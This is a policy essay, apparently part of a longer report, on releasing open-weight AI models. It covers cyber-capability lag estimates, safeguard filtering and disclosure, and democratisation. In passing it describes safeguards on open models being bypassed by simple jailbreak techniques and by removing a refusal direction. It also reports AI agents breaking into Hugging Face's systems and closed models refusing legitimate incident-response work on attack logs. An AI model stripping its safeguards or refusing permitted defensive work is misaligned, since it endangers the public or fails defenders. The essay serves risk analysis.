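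Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more realistic case, but the result is discouraging. Despite Moonshot AI's precautions, the published model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that the model's hacking ability developed alongside its programming ability. So the most promising safeguard is weakest against hacking, the danger for which governments have the best evidence.

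### What developers and hosts are asked to do

Concordia AI and Z.ai call filtering one of the most durable defences available, but they don't want developers to rely on it alone. They ask developers to test the most dangerous version an attacker could make, and to let auditors examine the weights as well as the answers. Developers should then place the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if people alter the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
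- **Yellow:** the developer should release the model in stages or limit access, for example to vetted researchers.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

An open model should reach the stricter zones at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot add controls later. Concordia AI and Z.ai also look to hosting sites such as Hugging Face to check who is using models and watch for misuse. Hosts have limited power because restrictions attached to a model often disappear when someone uploads an altered copy.

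Z.ai offers its GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. It let vetted security partners try the model first, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. This gave defenders some time, but Z.ai's framework does not mention removing any of the model's hacking ability before publication. Z.ai also leaves loss of control out of the framework, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Safety advocates who worry about thousands of copies that nobody can shut down would dispute that.

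Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues that safety increasingly depends on the system around the model, including what an AI agent has permission to do (Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). Focusing on that system makes sense for a business that wants to avoid accidents, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model sets its permissions.

Developers disclose little about any of these precautions. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language model families of 2025, each from a different organisation.

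| Safeguard | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing versions an attacker might make | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 of 10 |

A developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it. But two of the six model families that mentioned training data gave it no more than three sentences, and some described later safety training rather than the main training phase, when a model acquires most of its knowledge. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was among the families that mentioned none of the five safeguards. In July, CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 either, though the company has since signed the framework.

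Casper and colleagues think private companies have little incentive to improve their safeguards, since the work is expensive and no safeguard will withstand unlimited tampering. Developers also often don't publish how much text they filtered out or how much computing power they used to find it, which slows research. Outsiders struggle to work out, for example, why filtering seemed to work in *Deep Ignorance* but fail in gpt-oss.

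## Do open models help defenders or attackers more?

Developers struggle to remove hacking ability from a model that is good at programming, so publishing the weights gives that ability to both attackers and defenders. Supporters of open release expect defenders to benefit more, and usually cite open-source software as the precedent.

### The precedent of open-source software

Anyone can read the code of an open-source program and report flaws in it. Suppose a programmer at a bank notices that a widely used program copies incoming messages into memory without checking their length, so an overlong message could overwrite something important. She reports it, a maintainer adds the check, and the project releases an update that protects everyone who installs it. Criminals can read the code too, but supporters of open source argue that far more people have a reason to repair it. The method has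 a good record. Cloud computing, finance and telecommunications all run on open-source software, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

Researchers find most faults in an open model by testing its answers, as they would with a closed one. Publishing the weights doesn't let people read the model like source code, and nobody can point to the number that makes it give bad medical advice. Repairs don't spread as they do in open-source software either, since attackers can keep using the old version of the model.

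The precedent applies better to the code around a model. An AI agent runs inside a "harness", ordinary software that gives the model its tools and limits what it may do. Programmers can read and patch a harness like any other program. Another example is Hugging Face's Safetensors, a file format for storing weights that stops a downloaded model file from running hidden code on the user's machine.

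Capable models also make open-source software harder to defend. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the fix can appear in the public code before the update reaches users. Security specialists call this interval the patch gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. They gave the model only what was public when each version of Firefox came out and asked it for a web page that would steal a file from any visitor.

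GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total. Against the most recent versions, the model also needed a second, undisclosed flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about as much.

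Attackers can now use a published fix to work out, with little effort, how to exploit the flaw it repairs. Keeping source code private would help less than it once did, because Anthropic has shown that its Mythos model can work out what a Windows update fixed from the compiled program alone. Ament and colleagues don't claim that open models favour either attack or defence overall.

### How Hugging Face defended itself

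In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions to determine the order of events, which passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and which actions were decoys.

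The staff first sent the log to closed models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. According to Fortune (2026), the closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". So the staff ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the log and the stolen credentials in it inside the company.

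Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that a defender may need a model that no supplier can restrict during an emergency, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable hacking models. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier, and it was good enough because reconstructing an attack from a log is a different job from inventing one. Closed companies could also fix part of the problem by checking who their customers are. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Registration might have got Hugging Face its answers, but it would still have had to send the log to an outside company.

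Closed models carried out the attack. Fortune reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model among those responsible. But these were OpenAI's own agents in its own test, so we can learn little from the case about how well a closed service stops a criminal who signs up as a customer.

Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Companies need some hardware to follow this advice. A reader asked beneath the post whether a small business without an expensive server could do the same, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2.

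### "Defensive assets, not liabilities"

Nvidia and more than 100 partners founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open models, harnesses and other tools for finding and repairing flaws. The partners include security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as well as Microsoft, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. They ask policymakers to recognise open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and they warn that blanket restrictions would make everyone's defences depend on a few closed providers.

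The alliance accepts that attackers can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but replies that these risks "are not unique to open systems". That is true, but it leaves out how much the risks differ between open and closed systems. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while none of them worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic and were testing a competitor's model. But AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found that safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open models.

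A model can be both an asset and a liability. Mozilla could use GLM-5.3 to search Firefox for flaws, but it has to worry about everyone else who might do the same. The alliance's slogan is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants to ban all open models, but it isn't enough to decide whether to publish a particular one. The alliance asks for "rigorous evaluation" but doesn't explain what should happen when a model does badly, and neither does Amodei in his proposal for mandatory testing.

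Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, expects defenders to win because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both have a point. A browser maker can send one repair to hundreds of millions of people who barely notice it, but a hospital may first have to test an update against its medical equipment, and it has few people to do that.

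### Why biology may favour the attacker

Amodei used biology as his example when he questioned the July industry letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. In his statement for Anthropic, he feared that sufficiently capable models would let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he said, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American government's crash programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines.

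| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of attack | GLM-5.3 built each Firefox attack within two days | Quick, if models become as capable as Amodei fears |
| Speed of defence | About a week for a browser update, much longer for a hospital | Years, in Amodei's estimate |
| Cost of attack | About $1,000 of computing for each Firefox version, once the researchers had prepared | Common materials, plus whatever laboratory skill the model cannot replace |
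| Cost of defence | One repair, which costs almost nothing to copy | Trials, factories and a dose for each person |
| Who must act | The software's maker, then whoever runs the machine | Scientists, regulators, manufacturers, health services and the public |

The main difference between cybersecurity and biosecurity is that a model can do more of the defender's work in cybersecurity. A software fix is text, so a model that finds a flaw can often write the fix as well. A model could design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, make it and persuade others to take it, and faster design wouldn't shorten those steps.

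Amodei compares attack and defence only from the moment an attack begins, which makes defence look slower than it has to be. Governments can stockpile protective equipment and start checking who orders dangerous genetic material years before an attack. The attacker's side is also uncertain, since nobody has shown that a model can enable a novice to complete the laboratory work. The testing that Amodei proposes could measure only what the attacker gains from a model, not how fast a country could vaccinate its people.

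If he is right about biology, a developer can treat the two subjects differently. Hugging Face's staff would have lost nothing if the developer of their model had filtered virology out of its training data.

### Measuring how far open models trail

In hacking, defenders also get a head start if they can use a closed model before attackers can download an equally capable open one. The capability lag between closed and open models determines how long that head start lasts. Researchers measure the lag by giving open and closed models the same tasks, finding the earlier closed model that did about as well as today's best open one, and counting the months between their releases.

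AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

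Open models did worse on long tasks, where a model carries out a whole attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell behind a seven-month-old Anthropic model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months overall. In its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

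AISI considered the long tasks weaker evidence, because it had only a few simulated networks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or had lost track of the task. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular favours the second explanation, attributing the gap less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over a long operation. If so, the lag is shorter for a skilled gang, whose members can step in when the model gets stuck, than for an amateur who needs it to do everything.

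Open models were also much cheaper. A long attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts help a great deal if the model succeeds one time in 30, but not if it stalls at the same point every time.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 465* that the July result showed the gap shrinking between models that companies can control and models that nobody can. Later estimates don't show it shrinking further. The table adds Barry's figures from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and figures from AISI's December test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Faisal (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. The last row covers general ability and comes from Epoch AI,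 which also published Barry's estimate.

| Estimate | Open models measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| AISI, hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | The best since January 2026 | 4 on average |

Epoch AI had earlier put the general lag at three months. Differences this small may come from the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests for models from different periods. The gap seems to vanish if the test is so old that every good model scores close to full marks, or so hard that every model scores zero. At the end of 2025, every model publicly tested on Irregular's suite of long hacking tasks had scored 0%, so the suite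 would have shown no lag.

These figures also describe only the past. AISI warned that its July result did not predict how soon open models would repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

### Counting from 7 April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, an open equivalent would arrive between 7 August and 7 November. At the slower pace of 2025, it would have arrived between October 2026 and February 2027.

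Kimi K3 performed worse than leading American models in two tests of cyberattack ability. It completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, whereas an updated Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten in May, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. On a test built from 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, NIST reported that K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

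GLM-5.3 has a better claim. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That puts their release at the end of August, a little under five months after Mythos Preview. A month later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

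Barry's estimate conflicts with this, because six to seven months before August is January or February, which would mean GLM-5.3 had not caught up with a model from April. GLM-5.3 also trailed the leading closed models in Irregular's October tests, although it completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, a record for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview at building an attack on a single program before any open model could match Mythos Preview at taking over a network.

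Kimi K3.1 Pro largely settles whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview. Its weights came out in early November, just under seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, and AISI had found it comparable even to the later Mythos 5. Depending on the kind of hacking, an open equivalent appeared at the end of August or in early November, and both dates fall within the range that AISI's July figures implied.

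The date that matters for defenders is the release of the weights. AISI's lag of about four and a half months runs from the June release of Mythos 5 to the October launch of K3.1 Pro, when Moonshot AI still controlled access. Defenders had a few more weeks before anyone could download the model.

### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders given early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But finding a flaw protects users only once it is repaired and they install the repair. The Firefox experiment suggests that the most dangerous period is after a repair is published but before users install it, because attackers can use the repair to locate the flaw. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep repairs private until they are ready to send out, and to release finished updates sooner. Firefox and Chrome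 now update every week, but GLM-5.3 can still exploit a published repair faster than that.

By October the people doing this work were under strain. So many critical flaws became public that month that some called it "Black October". Each disclosure let defenders repair a flaw, but also gave attackers a chance to exploit it before they did.

A few weeks earlier Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 was already public and little seemed to have changed. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he mostly stood by this but was now "nervous about it". He doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software. He also pointed out that a working attack is only one step towards harm, because someone with the Firefox attack still has to get people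 to visit the page.

Organisations that make no software can still use the time to tighten their own systems. AISI's December tests give a rough idea of how much this helps. K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on a small company network where it started inside and every machine ran antivirus software. It succeeded in one of ten, at a cost of about $42, on a version where it started outside, the machines had the latest security updates and staff accounts had fewer permissions. It failed all 12 attempts on a network that reviewers had checked for known ways in. The samples are small, AISI changed several things at once, and no human defenders were watching, but the results suggest that routine precautions such as installing updates promptly help.

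Those precautions may not be enough for long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into that last network in every run they completed. AISI expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of today's best closed models during 2027.

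## Does release spread capacity and understanding in practice?

The case for accepting the danger of open-weight models that can hack depends partly on what the public has gained from open models so far. Open-source researchers promised that release would spread the capacity to build AI, lower the barriers to using it and help outsiders understand it. Download records, prices and published research now provide some evidence on each promise.

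### Who makes and adapts open models

Hugging Face's data is the best available guide to who takes part. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than two million public models for 2025. About half of those models had fewer than 200 downloads.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face's weekly download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked for the company, which gave the team access to internal logs. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, leaving 851,000 models. Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%.

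Much of this change followed the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Image generators of its type went from less than 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year, and thousands of people trained small add-ons that gave Stable Diffusion new artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than half. This is the clearest case of a release spreading capacity. People also adapted the model to make images of child sexual abuse, which is some of the best-documented harm from an open release.

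The records contain more evidence about adapting models than about making them. Three online groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading language models and found that 69% of the new adaptations posted in February 2026 started from Alibaba's Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024. Thousands of people can now adapt a language model, but most of them depend on the same supplier. Longpre and colleagues also found that downloads became more concentrated in 2025, after years of spreading out.

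Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. A widely used program called vLLM automatically downloads one of Meta's old models whenever its developers test their code, though hardly anyone uses that model. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers. Results also depend on the counting method. Longpre and colleagues credited Chinese organisations with 17.1% of recent downloads, partly because they counted individuals and online groups separately, while Hugging Face put the share of Chinese models over the past year at 41%. Broad trends that appear in several datasets, such as Qwen's rise, are more reliable than any single percentage.

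Open release has spread the capacity to adapt models but has done little to spread the capacity to build them from scratch. A member of an online forum for open models wrote that people could no longer make a good model "in a garage or a small university lab".

### Why people choose open models, or give up on them

That forum is r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit community for people who run language models on their own machines. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts from March 2023 to January 2025 and used software to sort them by subject. They picked out the most-commented posts on relevant subjects and closely read a sample of 134 posts (the paper also gives 124) and 2,270 comments. One researcher coded the material and discussed it with the others.

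Members mostly wanted control. One complained that a company had changed its model without warning and broken their work. Another used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' words private. Some wanted models that refused nothing, for purposes such as horror fiction and erotic role-play, and one compared the filters on closed models to "a dull knife that can't cut". Removable safeguards, which safety advocates regard as the central danger of open weights, were a reason for these users to choose an open model.

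Cost was a reason both to adopt open models and to avoid them. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home used $20 of electricity, while the cheapest commercial service would have charged $400. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to pay for itself. Both could be right, because the first figure excludes the price of the machine. Running models at home saves money for someone who already owns the hardware or keeps it busy.

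Members also found the software hard to install, and one asked why it should be harder than installing Firefox. Others said closed models worked well in more languages, which counts against the hope that open models would serve languages large companies neglect. However, the posts end in the month DeepSeek released R1, and open models have improved greatly since.

The forum also provides a partial counterexample to Yoav Artzi's argument that volunteers cannot contribute a training run the way they contribute a software fix. One member shared a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, and others then donated the computing power for versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights. But this was fine-tuning, which starts from a model that somebody else has already paid to train.

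Lee and colleagues give a good account of why enthusiasts like open models. Their study can't show how common those reasons are, because people who tried an open model, failed to install it and went back to ChatGPT had little reason to keep posting. The researchers also left out posts only about closed models.

### Cheap to rent, expensive to run

Businesses that rent open models have made large savings. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) analyses traffic on a service that passes companies' requests to many models. Open-weight models handled 11% of the tokens in April 2026 and 36% in July, at about a seventh of the price of frontier models. According to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026), their share reached 62% on 22 August.

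Comparing average prices exaggerates the saving from open models, because customers tend to send harder work to expensive closed ones. In Vercel's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, a cheap closed model, cost about a sixth of the average price on the service, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a cheap open one, cost about a sixteenth. The open model was still cheaper by a factor of about 2.7, although the two may not do equally good work.

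Strong open models can still be expensive to use. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Companies paid the higher price because these models could do work they had previously given to closed models.

Renting brings only some of the benefits that r/LocalLLaMA's members wanted. The customer's data goes to another company's servers, as it would with a closed model. But if that company raises its prices or changes the model, the customer can often find the same weights at another host. Someone who wants complete control has to run the model on their own hardware, which is harder the larger the model is.

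DigitalOcean calculates the memory a model needs by multiplying the number of weights by the bits used to store each one, then dividing by eight to get bytes. The table applies this formula at four bits per weight, a common way to shrink a model.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | A machine that could hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model downloaded in 2025 | 406 million | 0.2 GB | A phone |
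| Small language model | 8 billion | 4 GB | A laptop |
| Model of the size Answer.AI fine-tuned in 2024 | 70 billion | 35 GB | A desktop with two gaming graphics cards |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A server with eight of Nvidia's largest data-centre processors |

Each model also needs some memory for the text it is working on. Kimi K3's published files are slightly larger than the table suggests because Moonshot AI stored some of the weights at higher precision. According to NVIDIA, K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights, about 4%, for any one token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different weights and the server has to keep them all in memory.

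K3 therefore needs 350 times as much memory as a model that fits on a laptop. Most people download small models. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for about 75% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The average rose because a minority with powerful machines had moved to huge models. Many of the small models only sort or label text and images, so the median reflects what people need as well as what they can afford.

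Staff can be as scarce as hardware. Carey (2026) writes in *Mozilla Report* that companies still struggle to put open models into everyday use, even though those models now match closed ones on coding and general knowledge tests.

Free weights have not closed the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while adoption probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures include closed models, and adoption might have been lower without open ones. But anyone with an internet connection could already download capable models for free, so price cannot be the main obstacle.

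Release has delivered the second promised benefit to businesses that rent AI and to people satisfied with small models, but it has done much less for universities and hospitals that want to run frontier models themselves.

### What outsiders have learned from open weights

The evidence for the third promise is strongest in research on safety and on how models work. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied how chat models refuse harmful requests. They recorded a model's internal numbers as it read harmful and harmless requests, then calculated the average difference between the two. The model largely stopped refusing when they removed this single pattern, and refused even harmless requests when they added it. They found such a pattern in 13 open chat models.

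With a closed model, only the developer's own staff could have done this, and outsiders would have had to trust their account. The discovery explained why refusals were so easy to remove, but it also showed attackers how to do so with little effort. Lee and colleagues cite it as an example of both what researchers gain from open models and the danger of releasing them.

Other researchers used open weights to make models safer. Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred examples of safe answers when fine-tuning Llama made it much less likely to follow harmful instructions. But adding too many made it refuse reasonable requests.

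Scientists who use language models as instruments need to know what a model was trained on and to be able to use the same model again later. Some psychologists use a model to test whether people could perform a language task just by knowing which words tend to occur together. If a model trained only on text does as well as people do, then word patterns may be enough. But if the test was in the model's training data, the model will do well for that reason instead, and the psychologists may wrongly conclude that word patterns are enough. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* warns that researchers can't easily rule this out with closed models, and that nobody can repeat an experiment if a company changes or withdraws the model.

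Published weights make scientific analyses easier to reproduce, but weights alone do not reveal whether a test was in the training data. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends that scientists consider open-weight models because others can retrieve the same model years later. Even then, an exact repeat may require the same software, settings and hardware.

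### What Pythia and OLMo add

EleutherAI designed its Pythia models, released in 2023, to help researchers study how language models learn. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained them all on the same public text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints of each, so researchers can see when an ability appeared and what text the model had been trained on by then.

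Stella Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to study gender bias. They went back to checkpoints from late in training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining training text, and continued training. The resulting models showed less stereotyping on a standard test. Because nothing else had changed, the researchers could attribute the difference to the pronouns. A researcher with only the final weights could have measured the bias but not rerun the end of training to find one of its causes.

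Ai2's OLMo models offer similar access but are larger and use more recent methods. In 2025 Ai2 released a tool that takes an answer from OLMo and finds passages in the training data with the same wording. People who can't program can use it to check whether the model is repeating its training data, though matching wording does not prove that a passage caused the answer.

Few releases offer this much. Longpre and colleagues found that 79.3% of downloads in 2022 were of models whose developers had made the training data available, compared with about 39% by 2025. Part of the fall may come from a change in the kinds of models people download, since many popular models in 2022 were small ones for classifying text and images. Even so, the typical open model now allows less investigation than it did. Many people on r/LocalLLaMA would not miss the data. One called a language model's source "economically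 useless", because hardly anyone could afford to repeat the training.

### Can civil-society groups use the access?

*Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* predicts that more open systems will help independent researchers and civil-society groups look for harmful bias and check companies' claims. There is much less evidence of campaigners and charities doing this than of scientists doing it.

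One good example depended on open data. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch examined LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images and their captions that had helped to train Stable Diffusion. After reviewing less than 0.0001% of the collection, it found links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children, some with names or other details that made the children easy to trace. LAION, the German non-profit that built the collection, promised to remove the links. The investigators needed to understand children's rights and look through pictures, but not to interpret a model's weights, which by themselves would not have shown whose photographs were in the collection.

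An audit like Arditi's requires specialist training and, for K3, a server that few charities could buy, though they could rent one. Research on open government data suggests what may happen when access is free but skills and computing power are not. *Sustainable open data ecosystems through data quality, governance, and infrastructure* describes how businesses have made disproportionate use of such data and often given little back. Charities can work with universities, as many do in other fields, but they still need someone to pay for the work.

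The third promise has therefore held up best for trained researchers, who have used open weights to learn things they could not have learned from closed services. The wider public benefits mostly through these researchers, and benefits more when developers also publish the data.

### The argument that openness leaves power where it was

Some critics think that even complete openness would leave the largest companies in charge. Widder, Whittaker and West made this argument in *Open (For Business)* (2023) and developed it in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). Meredith Whittaker runs the foundation behind the private messaging app Signal, and Sarah Myers West works at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The three authors do not oppose openness, and their argument does not depend on fear of misuse.

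They first object to the comparison with open-source software. A programmer with a laptop can change an open-source program and share a version as good as the original. But a model is only one part of an AI system, which also requires computing power, large amounts of data, people to label the data and rate the model's answers, and a way to reach customers. A few companies control most of these, and publishing a model does not transfer any of them.

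Widder and colleagues also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. Much of the field builds models with PyTorch, Meta's free toolkit, so Meta gets improvements from outsiders and recruits who already know its tools. A start-up that adapts an open model usually rents computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so a free model can bring them more business.

Finally, Widder and colleagues argue that companies use the word "open" to influence policy. If lawmakers believe that open models already provide competition, they may see less need for antitrust cases, labour protections or privacy rules. The researchers accept that the most open systems allow some useful oversight and let people build on existing models, but they deny that this is enough to disturb the concentration of power.

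The figures on downloads and hardware support much of this. Individuals now do a large share of the adapting, but companies still train the models they start from. Qwen's rise since 2024 cut Meta's share of new adaptations from 44% to 11%, which shows that openness can displace a market leader. But Alibaba, which develops Qwen and took Meta's place, is also one of the world's largest cloud companies.

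Similarly, Mozilla reports that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. The public may still have gained substantially, because low revenue is partly a result of low prices, and customers keep what they save. But the companies selling closed models still collect nearly all the revenue available for the next round of training.

### Four things people mean by democratising AI

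Whether this counts as a failure depends on what openness was supposed to achieve. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) sets out four meanings of "democratising", which Seger also used in her paper on highly capable models. The table applies them to what release has done so far.

| What people want to share | What publishing weights has done | What it cannot provide |
|---|---|---|
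| Use of AI | Lowered prices and allowed private use | Internet access, hardware, software that beginners can install |
| Development | Let thousands of people adapt models | The money, data and computing power to train a frontier model |
| Profits | Saved customers money and created work for companies that host or adapt models | Any duty on the winners to share their gains |
| Governance | Let outsiders examine some of a company's decisions | A say in those decisions |

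Seger and colleagues consider governance the most important of the four goals, because the other three can conflict with what the public wants. If citizens preferred to restrict a dangerous model, respecting their choice would mean fewer people could use or develop it. They conclude that wider access is good only when it serves the people it affects.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that democratising AI requires democratic governance. It names as early steps Meta's Community Forums, which asked members of the public to discuss AI policy, and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which used public opinion to help write principles for a model. Anthropic did this without publishing the model's weights, so public participation does not depend on open release. But both companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers,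 and people who disliked the result could not take the model and change it.

### Replies, and who would pay for more

Open-source researchers can accept most of this and still defend release. Lee and colleagues think the critics overlook what people gain from it even when full democratisation is out of reach. The person who used a model in therapy needed one that worked offline and kept patients' words private, and an open model met that need without a share of Alibaba's computing power. This is a strong reply about individual freedom, but it does not answer the critics' point about the balance of power between companies and everyone else.

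If computing power is the main obstacle, governments could pay for it. The French government helped fund BLOOM, a 2022 language model that works in 46 languages. Hugging Face coordinated the more than 1,000 volunteers who built it. Seger and colleagues use the project to show that contributors need organisation and money as well as permission to take part.

Recent programmes have relied more on companies. In mid-2025 South Korea chose five, including LG's research arm and SK Telecom, to build competitive national models, and by February 2026 three Korean models were among the most popular new ones on Hugging Face. That gives Korea more independence from America and China, but large firms hold most of the new capacity. Switzerland and the European Union have also funded open models. Most models still run best on Nvidia's processors, so part of any public spending on computing will probably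 go to one of the industry's most powerful companies. Widder and colleagues could cite these programmes in support of their view, since governments would not need to buy computing power if publishing weights were enough.

Without public money, open models depend on companies that may change their minds. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain and lose by being open. They found that short-term benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs, so companies must be releasing models for longer-term reasons, which can disappear. Chatham House gives the example of Mistral, a French start-up that launched as an open-source laboratory in 2023 but kept its Mistral Large model closed early the next year.

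When a company stops publishing models, people keep the ones they have, but they quickly want something newer. According to Hugging Face, interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average. A clinic with a working system may keep it for years, but someone who wants to stay close to the frontier depends on companies continuing to publish new models.

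## Where to draw the line, and whether a rule could hold

Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to publish their next model. Proposals for lawmakers range from leaving open models alone to forbidding the release of the most dangerous ones, but a rule made in one country doesn't bind developers in another.

### Six possible rules

Howard and the policy writers at a16z would punish harmful uses of AI but put no special limits on publishing weights. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance took a similar position in December, partly because open models lower costs.

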